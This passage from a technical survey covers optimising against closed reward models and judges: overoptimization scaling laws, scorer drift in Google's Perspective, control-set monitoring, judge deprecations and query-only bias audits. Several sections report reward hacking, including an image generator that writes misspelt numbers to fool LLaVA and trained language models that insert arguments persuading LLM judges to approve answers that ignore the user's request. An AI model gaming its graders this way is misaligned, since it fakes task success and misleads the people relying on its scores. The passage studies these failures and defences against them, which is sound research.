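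The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and for reinforcement learning at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N gives:

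| N | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, a customer who buys 60,000 queries for one answer gets a worse answer, on average, than a customer who buys 16. The decline is slow because the divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a long run can move much further from the original model.

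PPO and best-of-N both use only the reward model's scores, which is exactly what an API returns.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds an average of $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of gold reward, or half a point if $X$ and $Z$ have equal variance. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

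Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more preference data also led to higher gold rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiment varied the amount of data but didn't yield an explicit law for it. A customer usually knows neither the size of a commercial scorer nor how much preference data it was trained on. Retraining the reward model during optimization also helps, but only the provider of a closed scorer can do that. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each round, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward.

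Collecting the labels before training doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-style methods, which don't train a reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

### Pictures that fool their graders

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes a clear case of gaming in images. A generator was trained with the reward based on LLaVA's descriptions, explained earlier, on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. It learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of learning to count, and the writing misled LLaVA. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

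Vision models tend to trust written words over the objects in a picture. This weakness was already known, but the generator learned to exploit it in LLaVA from only one score per picture, without access to LLaVA's gradient. In another run, which rewarded large JPEG files, the generator ended up producing pure noise.

The same paper gives an idea of how many queries overoptimization takes. In the ImageReward comparison with DPOK, the researchers also checked the pictures with the LAION aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 queries. The researchers didn't consider the effect severe, and the pictures were still good at 20,000 queries. At one query per second, 25,000 queries take about seven hours, so an ordinary rate limit would hardly have delayed the drop.

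More recent image models have the same problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Janus-Pro-1B on different rewards and tracked eight metrics. Training on HPS, the human-preference scorer, raised HPS and the aesthetic score but made the pictures match their prompts less well. Soon after 1,200 steps, the metrics began to collapse. Training on an object detector improved the match with the prompt but made the pictures less attractive. Under every reward, the generator produced structural faults such as duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

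*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which includes human evaluation, reports milder trade-offs of the same kind. Optimising PickScore tended to reduce image quality, and optimising for legible lettering slightly reduced aesthetic appeal.

### Judges that accept bad answers

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with language-model judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before grading. They trained smaller judges on its grades, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these judges graded immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used GRPO to train three small language models on the judges' grades for up to 1,200 steps.

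With the judges that didn't reason, the training reward rose while the gold judge's grades fell. With the reasoning judges, both rose, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained models were getting high grades without doing what the user had asked. The answers contained arguments that led the judge to approve of them, even though the grading instructions already included a rule meant to prevent this sort of manipulation.

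The trick also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a closed judge that was never queried during training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini. A provider's rate limits and monitoring can't stop a search that runs on someone else's open judge.

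One result does support keeping part of a judge secret. The reasoning judges led to high gold grades only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its grades, so a provider that returns grades but not reasoning probably makes this kind of imitation harder.

A customer can look for some of these weaknesses before training. To predict which ones a model will exploit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses how often the model already writes a given kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepts it. The customer can estimate both rates from queries alone.

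### Does a gradient make gaming worse?

Hiding the gradient could still help if score-only methods gamed scorers less. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods such as DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. Human ratings give it little support. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods. Trained annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts. The last two columns show how often they gave the top rating, "excellent":

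| Training | Uses the scorer's gradient? | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | Yes | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT | Yes | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | Yes | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO raised the score by nearly the same amount. DanceGRPO, the only one of the three trained without the gradient, lost the most on GenEval and had slightly fewer excellent ratings for realism than ReFL. SRPO had by far the best human ratings without raising HPSv2.1 at all. Shen and colleagues developed SRPO and wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so small differences in the table mean little, but nothing in it suggests that score-only training is safer.

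The evidence for gentle search methods is better. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared its own gradient method with best-of-50 and with direct noise optimisation, an unrestrained gradient search, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the aesthetic score as the reward and simple animal prompts, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures to those from direct noise optimisation 80% of the time, but to those from best-of-50 only 62% of the time. This suggests that best-of-50 did less damage than direct noise optimisation, although the study didn't compare the two directly. When the reward was for dark pictures, best-of-50 lost to MIRA 90% of the time, because the generator rarely produces such pictures by chance.

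How far a method pushes the score seems to matter more than whether it uses a gradient. Best-of-50 can't push the score far, since it can only choose from what the generator already makes. Demon needs no gradient either, yet it raised the aesthetic score by two points without improving ImageReward. Gao and colleagues also found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked quite similar at equal proxy scores.

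### Limiting what the replies reveal

Even if hiding the weights isn't enough, a provider can make each reply less informative. Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. Entrants submit predictions for a test whose answers the organisers keep secret, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how the scores leak the answers:

1. An entrant submits $k$ sheets of random answers.
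2. The entrant keeps the sheets that scored at least half, since these agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance.
3. The entrant combines the kept sheets by majority vote and submits the result.

Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The kept sheets are about 50.6% correct on average, while their majority vote is about 57% correct after 400 submissions and about 71% correct after 4,000. On new questions, the majority vote would be no better than a coin toss. In general, the false advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of questions. Rounding the scores to the nearest $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points here, doesn't change this growth rate.

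Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, returns a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Each success raises the score to beat, so further successes become rarer and reveal less. The error is at most proportional to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by 10, but the cube root of $\log k$ by only 1.26. In a simulation of the attack with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder had only a small bias.

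The leak may be slow when nobody is trying to exploit it. On 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality competition, there was little overfitting even with the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because a scorer's flaws are lasting features of the scorer, whereas a leaderboard's errors come from the chance makeup of a finite test. A provider could still use the same rule, but its effect would depend on the customer's method. In GRPO, most groups of eight outputs would receive identical scores, which would give the generator nothing to learn from. Best-of-N would still work, because the customer only needs to know when a new output beats the previous best. For 400 independent outputs without ties, the provider would reveal about 6.6 scores on average instead of 400.

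A limit per customer works only to the extent that the provider can tell customers apart. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data its guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges, described in the previous section, involved about 24,000 accounts.

### Defences that need no access to the scorer

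A customer of a closed scorer can still check the generator's outputs and restrain the generator, usually with a KL penalty. The evidence that this penalty prevents gaming is weak. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping, since the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty either. One reason may be that KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a small, well-aimed exploit may increase it much less than a change of style does.

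Early stopping requires knowing when to stop, and the reward can't show that because it keeps rising. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the developers looked at the pictures and picked the last version of the model before picture quality deteriorated. A developer could also estimate in advance where quality will peak. The first two rows of the best-of-N table above are enough to recover $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and predict a peak near N = 147. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. With real human ratings the estimate would be much rougher, and the formulas may not fit image generators.

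A cheaper way to find the turning point is to use a second scorer that takes no part in training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-OSS-120B only to grade their finished models. But a second scorer can miss the same flaws as the first, as GPT-4.1 did in the creative-writing test. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one intact picture and one with visible faults, and checked which one the scorers rated higher. Counting ties as half, ImageReward was right 68% of the time, HPS 53% and the LAION aesthetic score 42%, which is worse than guessing. None of these would have reliably detected the faults that training produced.

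The researchers then built a scorer for those faults by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to judge whether a picture contains anything unrealistic. They tuned the prompt on about 200 example pictures, and the scorer was right on 80% of the pairs. When they added it to the training reward alongside HPS, realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, although the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Combining HPS with the object detector had helped only partly. A customer can add such a scorer to a commercial one without the provider's help, but then needs a different scorer to check the results independently.

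Even a scorer used only for checking becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who trains 50 versions and keeps the one it rates highest has in effect run best-of-50 on it. The Ladder's rule of replacing the current version only when a new one scores clearly better helps here too. Blum and Hardt suggest that this practice may explain why heavy use of a hidden test sometimes does little harm.

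SRPO suggests another way to reduce a scorer's biases. It scores the same picture with two texts, one naming a wanted quality such as realism and the other an unwanted one, and trains on the difference between the scores. If the scorer adds 0.02 to reddish pictures regardless of the text, the subtraction removes that bonus. An API customer could do the same with two queries per picture, but Shen and colleagues tested the idea only with the scorer's gradient.

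Human spot checks remain the best protection against exploits that no automatic scorer detects. Researchers discovered both the misspelt turtles and the manipulative answers by looking at outputs. A few dozen examples may be enough to find an obvious trick, but measuring a small decline takes more. With 400 votes between old and new pictures, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 55–45 preference is only just distinguishable from a tie. Even 400 votes is far fewer than the 25,000 queries in the wolf example.

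MIRA tries to prevent gaming during a search over the source noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that limiting changes to the noise isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. They therefore penalise changes in the distribution of pictures. If $z_0$ is the original noise and $z$ the current noise, the search minimises

$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\big)\Big]$$

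Here $x_0$ is the finished picture, $x_t$ is a partly denoised array, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $s$ is the generator's estimate of the direction towards more probable arrays. The sum replaces an intractable KL divergence and can be computed using only the generator.

In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to those of direct noise optimisation 80.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 55.8% of the time on the newer SDXL. On the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, people preferred MIRA to ReNO, a similar noise-search method, 63.4% of the time. MIRA's pictures also stayed closer to the original generator's by CMMD, a separate measure of the distance between sets of pictures (0.063 against 0.281, lower is better). With a reward for darkness, direct noise optimisation turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black, while MIRA kept the cat.

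These results all come from the version that follows the reward's gradient. For scorers without a gradient, Zhai and colleagues propose MIRA-DPO, which learns from preferences between pairs of pictures. They demonstrate it only on JPEG file size, using two example prompts (a blue pig and a yellow rabbit). Both animals stayed recognisable with MIRA-DPO, while direct noise optimisation left nearly blank pictures. An API customer can compute the penalty without the provider's help, but there is hardly any evidence yet on how well it works with scores alone.

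## What happens when the provider changes or withdraws the scorer?

The methods described so far need a scorer that stays the same throughout, apart from random noise. But a provider can retrain the model behind an API at any time, and customers may not notice if the API's address stays the same. Scorer drift is a change over time in the scores an API gives to the same inputs.

### Old texts, new scores

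The best measurements of scorer drift are of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore texts that other researchers had already scored with it, then compared the old and new scores.

They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. Its makers scored the sentences before September 2020, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything in February 2023:

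| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5, which count as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences below 0.25 | About 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or above | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, according to the paper's table. (The figure is 49% in the text of both the preprint and the published version.) About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Perspective's scores for other attributes also changed, most of all for "threat".

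Many of the changes corrected mistakes. Pozzobon and colleagues list the prompts whose scores changed most. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11, and a harmless question about developing an internet-connected product dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts with unusual compound swear words went from low scores to high ones. The newer Perspective was probably the better classifier, but researchers still had a problem because it had no version numbers and Jigsaw, its operator, said it could not announce every update.

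The updates also affected HELM, a public benchmark comparing 37 language models. HELM scored each model's texts when the model joined and kept those scores. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts. The share of texts counted as toxic, HELM's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. One Microsoft model lost two places although its share stayed at 9.6%. The ranks make the drift look larger than it was, since many models had nearly equal shares and the least toxic models hardly moved, but people use such rankings to choose between models.

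Drift can also distort comparisons between methods. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it in late 2022. This measure is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement explaining the drop. UDDIA's developers had copied the scores of rival methods from an earlier paper, which used an older version of Perspective. When all the texts were scored with the same version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than in the published comparison.

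Rescoring only part of the data causes another error. Researchers often score new continuations but keep the published labels that divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when the same version of the scorer rates both prompts and continuations. This is probably because many prompts with an old "toxic" label are as harmless as the one about arthropods, so they rarely lead to toxic continuations.

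### An update in the middle of a training run

Pozzobon and colleagues studied evaluation and didn't train any models on drifting scores. The effect on training depends on what an update changes and how the training method uses the scores.

If an update raises every score by the same amount, GRPO is almost unaffected, because it only compares outputs within a group. The exception is a group scored partly before the update and partly after it. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, and four score 0.70 before the update while the other four score 0.75 after it. The later four get an advantage of +1 and the earlier four get −1, only because of when they were scored.

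An update can also compress the scale. If it halves all the gaps between scores, GRPO's standardised advantages stay the same, but methods that weigh raw scores against a KL penalty keep the model closer to its starting point, as if the developer had doubled $\beta$. In the opening example with outputs A, B and C, C's ideal share at $\beta = 1$ would fall from 34% to 20%. An update can also change which texts a fixed threshold catches. A developer who penalised every text scoring above 0.5 would have stopped penalising nearly half of the prompts that Perspective scored as toxic in 2020.

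Updates are most serious when they change how the scorer ranks outputs, because the generator then has a new target. Training may undo some of its earlier progress, and stored preference pairs may disagree with new scores. Pairs with close scores are the most likely to flip, as they are with judge noise. A developer can average out noise by repeating the query, but after an update this only confirms the new ranking. A generator trained first on stored pairs and then on live scores, as Thomson was, could therefore unlearn in the second stage part of what it learned in the first.

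A rising reward is also harder to interpret. Write $\bar r$ for an average score from the old scorer and $\bar r'$ for one from the updated scorer, with subscripts for outputs from an earlier and a later generator. The rise on the developer's chart is

$$\bar r'_{\text{later}} - \bar r_{\text{earlier}} = \big(\bar r'_{\text{later}} - \bar r'_{\text{earlier}}\big) + \big(\bar r'_{\text{earlier}} - \bar r_{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

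The first bracket is the generator's improvement by the new scorer's standards, and the second is drift. On the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, a reward of one minus toxicity would have risen from 0.71 to 0.81 on the same text. Suppose a training run's reward goes from 0.71 to 0.84, and the developer then rescores saved outputs from the earlier generator with the new scorer and gets 0.81. Drift accounts for 0.10 of the rise and training for 0.03. The developer can make this calculation only if they saved the outputs. They can't measure the generator's improvement by the old standards, because the old scorer is gone.

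The scorer is much less likely to change during a short job than a long one. At one query per second, a 400-query search for one picture takes less than seven minutes, while a training run as long as Flow-GRPO's takes nearly 17 days. If updates came at random, once every three months on average, the chance of one during the search would be about 0.005%, and during the training run about 17%. Over a year, someone who searches for one picture at a time will still have pictures chosen by different versions of the scorer, but each search will almost certainly use only one version.

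### Monitoring with a control set

Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmarks such as HELM to keep a fixed control set of texts, rescore it whenever a new model joins, and rescore every earlier model if the results change. An API customer can do the same during training:

1. Before training, the developer saves a set of outputs exactly as they are, gets their scores, and records the date.
2. At regular intervals, the developer sends the same outputs again with the same settings.
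3. For each output, the program subtracts the old score from the new one, then averages the differences.
4. If the average is further from zero than chance would explain, the developer pauses training.

The number of outputs depends on the smallest shift $\delta$ worth detecting and the standard deviation $s$ of the paired differences. For a test with 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm) and 80% power (an 80% chance of catching a real shift of size $\delta$),

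$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this gives 196, so about 200 outputs are enough. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.007, and the alarm sounds when it is more than 0.014 from zero. Smaller shifts cost much more to detect:

| Shift to detect | Outputs in the control set |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 785 |
| 0.02 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 32 |

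Rescoring the same outputs at each check takes far fewer queries than scoring new ones. If scores vary from output to output with a standard deviation of 0.27, a developer who compared fresh random samples would need about 2,900 outputs at each check to detect a shift of 0.02, and would have to draw them all from an unchanged generator. Rescoring a control set of 200 after every 5,000 training queries adds only 4% to the bill.

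Frequent checks increase the risk of false alarms. With ten independent checks at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each at 0.5% brings that chance back to about 5% but raises the required number of outputs to 333. False alarms are a problem only with noisy judges. If a scorer always gives the same output the same score, a single changed score shows that the scorer was updated, and the developer needs the rest of the control set only to estimate the update's average effect.

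When the alarm is real, the developer can use the control set to convert old scores to the new scale, for example by fitting a straight line. This corrects a uniform shift or a change of scale, but if the scorer now ranks outputs in a different order, the developer needs to rescore all the stored outputs.

A control set misses several kinds of change. The average difference can stay at zero when half the scores rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, even though many pairs have switched order. Comparing the spread of the differences with the judge's normal noise, or counting reversed pairs, would reveal this. Rare changes are harder to catch. An update that affects one output in 1,000 leaves a set of 200 untouched 82% of the time. If it affects one in 100 and lowers those scores by 0.8, the average moves by only 0.008, too little to set off the alarm.

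The control set also becomes less useful as training continues. Outputs saved before training don't resemble what the generator makes later, so rescoring them can't reveal that the provider has fixed a flaw the generator had learned to exploit. The developer can partly solve this by adding recent outputs and their current scores at each check. Even a perfect control set can only reveal that the scores have changed, so the developer needs human ratings to learn whether the new scores are better.

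### When the inputs change and the scorer doesn't

A fixed control set also can't detect when a scorer is less reliable on new kinds of output, because an unchanged scorer would still give every item in the set its old score. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the cases it evaluates change. Detecting it requires new human ratings of new outputs.

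Kleinkop and colleagues' remedy is to keep rewriting the judge's prompt. Their PromptOps system stores the judge's scores alongside human ratings and selects one of several methods to revise the prompt, either on a schedule or whenever the recent error passes a threshold. They tested it on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, with GPT-5.4-nano and an open Gemma 4 model as judges. Repeated revision could restore accuracy after they induced a shift, but no single method or timing was best in every setting. The test was easier than real use because a human rating was available for every turn without delay.

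Revising the scorer's prompt changes the generator's training target just as a provider's update does, so the developer has to rescore stored outputs after every revision. But the developer knows when the prompt changed and can go back to the old one.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly judges go out of date when the models they grade improve. They trained three open models as judges, using three training methods on each. The judges saw two answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. One set of answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The other set came from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

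On DeepScaleR, all nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers. Good models making subtler mistakes could be one reason, but the mismatch between training and use must explain part of the loss, because judges trained on the newer answers mostly did worse on the older ones. Retraining on newer answers improved every judge's accuracy on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little loss on older answers. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training.

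These results are for mathematics, where one answer is objectively right, and may not carry over to beauty or toxicity. They do suggest that freezing a scorer has a drawback. A developer with a frozen copy of the 2020 Perspective would have had stable scores, but the copy would have kept penalizing arthropods. Retraining may keep a scorer accurate, but customers need the old version to stay available long enough to finish projects that depend on it.

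### Retired judges

Some providers offer dated snapshots, versions of a model that are supposed to stay fixed. A customer who calls a snapshot avoids planned updates, while one who calls a general name, or alias, may get a newer model. Not every scorer offers this choice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's moderation service has a single alias, "omni-moderation-latest", and that the model behind it may change.

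Snapshots don't last either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for several GPT-4 models. One was gpt-4-1106-preview, the standard judge in both AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first version of Arena-Hard, two well-known chatbot tests. It may have shut down earlier, since a customer replying to OpenAI's forum post *Deprecation notice* wrote that it had stopped working on 26 March. The page also listed GPT-4 Turbo, one of the two commercial judges in the larger Demon experiment.

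On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its listed snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. In more recent work, GPT-4.1 mini supplied the reward for training the image model Lens, and GPT-4.1 was the judge that the trained Llama model fooled on Arena-Hard-V2. This gives three months' notice, although OpenAI promises on the same page at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for all of these snapshots. Customers who fine-tuned one of these models as a judge will lose their version at the same time. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

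When a provider withdraws a judge, a benchmark's old results remain, but nobody can score new models with that judge. The benchmark's maintainers can switch to another judge and regrade every saved answer. If nobody saved the answers, the old results can't be compared with new ones.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective is closing. Jigsaw says the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that it won't directly help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

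After that date, researchers can't repeat the rescoring study or score new texts with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, conclude that benchmarks built on it can no longer be reproduced. They published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare future classifiers with a fixed record. To respect the original licences, the archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be online. They also recommend recording the query date, the threshold and, where possible, the API version with any archived score.

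They ask Google to release the models and annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to an organisation that can maintain it. The benchmarking platform Dynabench is a precedent for such a transfer, having moved from Meta to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, but it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Developers can keep a copy of Detoxify indefinitely, but its scores are not interchangeable with Perspective's, so anyone who switches in the middle of a project has to rescore everything.

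An archive of old scores has limited use for training, because the generator keeps producing new outputs. If the provider's terms allow it, a developer can use the months before a scorer is retired to score the generator's own outputs and train a surrogate on those scores. After the shutdown, the developer can no longer update the surrogate to correct its errors on later outputs. In the TDM-R1 experiments, freezing the surrogate held back training.

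## What can outsiders learn about a scorer they cannot open?

Researchers have learned most of what they know about Perspective's mistakes by sending it texts and comparing the scores. This method, called a query-only audit, requires only an ordinary account from the provider.

### How a query-only audit works

Most audits use matched pairs: two inputs that differ in one attribute and, as far as possible, in nothing else.

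1. The auditor picks an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, such as which group of people a sentence mentions.
2. The auditor writes or collects many pairs that differ only in that attribute.
3. The scorer rates both halves of each pair at about the same time, so that an update is unlikely to come between them.
4. The auditor subtracts one score from the other within each pair and checks whether the typical difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

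Hartmann and colleagues describe an early finding by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic just because they named an identity.

Translation is another way to make pairs. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In a small test, *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful English sentences into five other languages, and 34 of the sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. If each sentence were equally likely to score higher in either language, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

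An auditor can also edit a text and check whether the score changes when it shouldn't or stays the same when it should change. Perspective, for example, had an undocumented limit: it scored only the first 501 characters of each text. An auditor can find such a limit by moving an insult further back in a long text until it stops affecting the score. Aligning a language model to this score would not discourage incivility past the limit.

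Comparing scores with human labels tests a scorer's accuracy rather than its consistency. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's F1 score for detecting uncivil tweets from the US Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier gets that score if, for instance, a third of the tweets it flags are uncivil and it flags a third of all the uncivil tweets. The labels may partly explain the poor result, since the human coders were looking for political incivility, which isn't quite the same as toxicity.

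### The German test

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough translation audit of Perspective, found that Perspective rates German as more toxic than other languages. The audit began with about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 elsewhere. That gap alone is weak evidence of bias, because people in some countries may write ruder tweets.

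So the researchers took German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, translated them into English by machine, and scored both versions. The median was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the German original scored a median of 0.085 higher than its own translation. (The median of the differences doesn't have to equal the difference between the medians.)

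Machine translation could have produced this result by dropping swear words and slang, but when Nogara and colleagues ran the same test on Italian tweets, the median difference was only −0.006. They report similar results from translating 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. German summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher than English ones.

Moderators usually act on scores above a threshold, so a difference of 0.085 can greatly change how many tweets they remove. At 0.7, the threshold that Perspective recommends, a platform would remove ten times more of the tweets in German than in translation. Across all the thresholds in the study, the median increase was about 430%.

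The study's claim that the bias is greatest for the most toxic tweets is weaker than it looks. The claim is based on a correlation of 0.9 between the German score and the gap between the German and English scores. But the gap is the German score minus the English one, and most of the English scores were close to zero, so the gap would rise with the German score almost regardless of the cause.

Because of the bias, a multilingual model rewarded for low toxicity could raise its reward by answering German users in English. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, removes the bias only if all the answers in the group are in the same language.

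The German scores also had spikes. A handful of values, each repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than a tenth of all scores for the German-speaking countries, while scores elsewhere formed a smooth curve. Nogara and colleagues found that letters such as ä and ü didn't explain the spikes, since tweets without them had the same pattern and Swedish tweets, which also use ä, had no spikes. Particular words didn't explain them either. Two classifiers that used vocabulary to identify the affected tweets did no better than chance. The researchers suspect a fault in the model or its training data, but they had no access to either.

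### Misleading pairs and missing tests

A matched pair can mislead if the edit changes more than the auditor intended. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested whether four open image scorers favour lighter or darker skin. The method needs only scores, so an API customer could use it too. On 54 computer-generated faces, the LAION aesthetics predictor gave higher scores to versions with darker skin. Picking the best of four such versions would have shifted the skin tone by about one level on a six-level scale.

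On 210 photographs of real people, the preference was less than a sixth as large and in the opposite direction. The original photograph tended to score highest, and the score fell whether the edit made the skin lighter or darker. As a placebo, Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The score fell about as much, so the editing seems to have caused most of the drop.

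Image scorers may still be racially biased, because lightness is only one part of how people look. Xu describes a larger audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that varied race as a whole. After they optimised pictures for ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the Black subjects counted as White.

Auditors can use a placebo to fix a bad pair, but they can't detect a problem that nobody thought to test for. Even if 1,000 pairs reveal no problem, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, since a scorer with that rate passes all 1,000 about 5% of the time. This bound applies only to pairs like the ones tested, so checking English sentences about religion doesn't bound the failure rate on German sentences.

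### One scorer for labels, filters and grades

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

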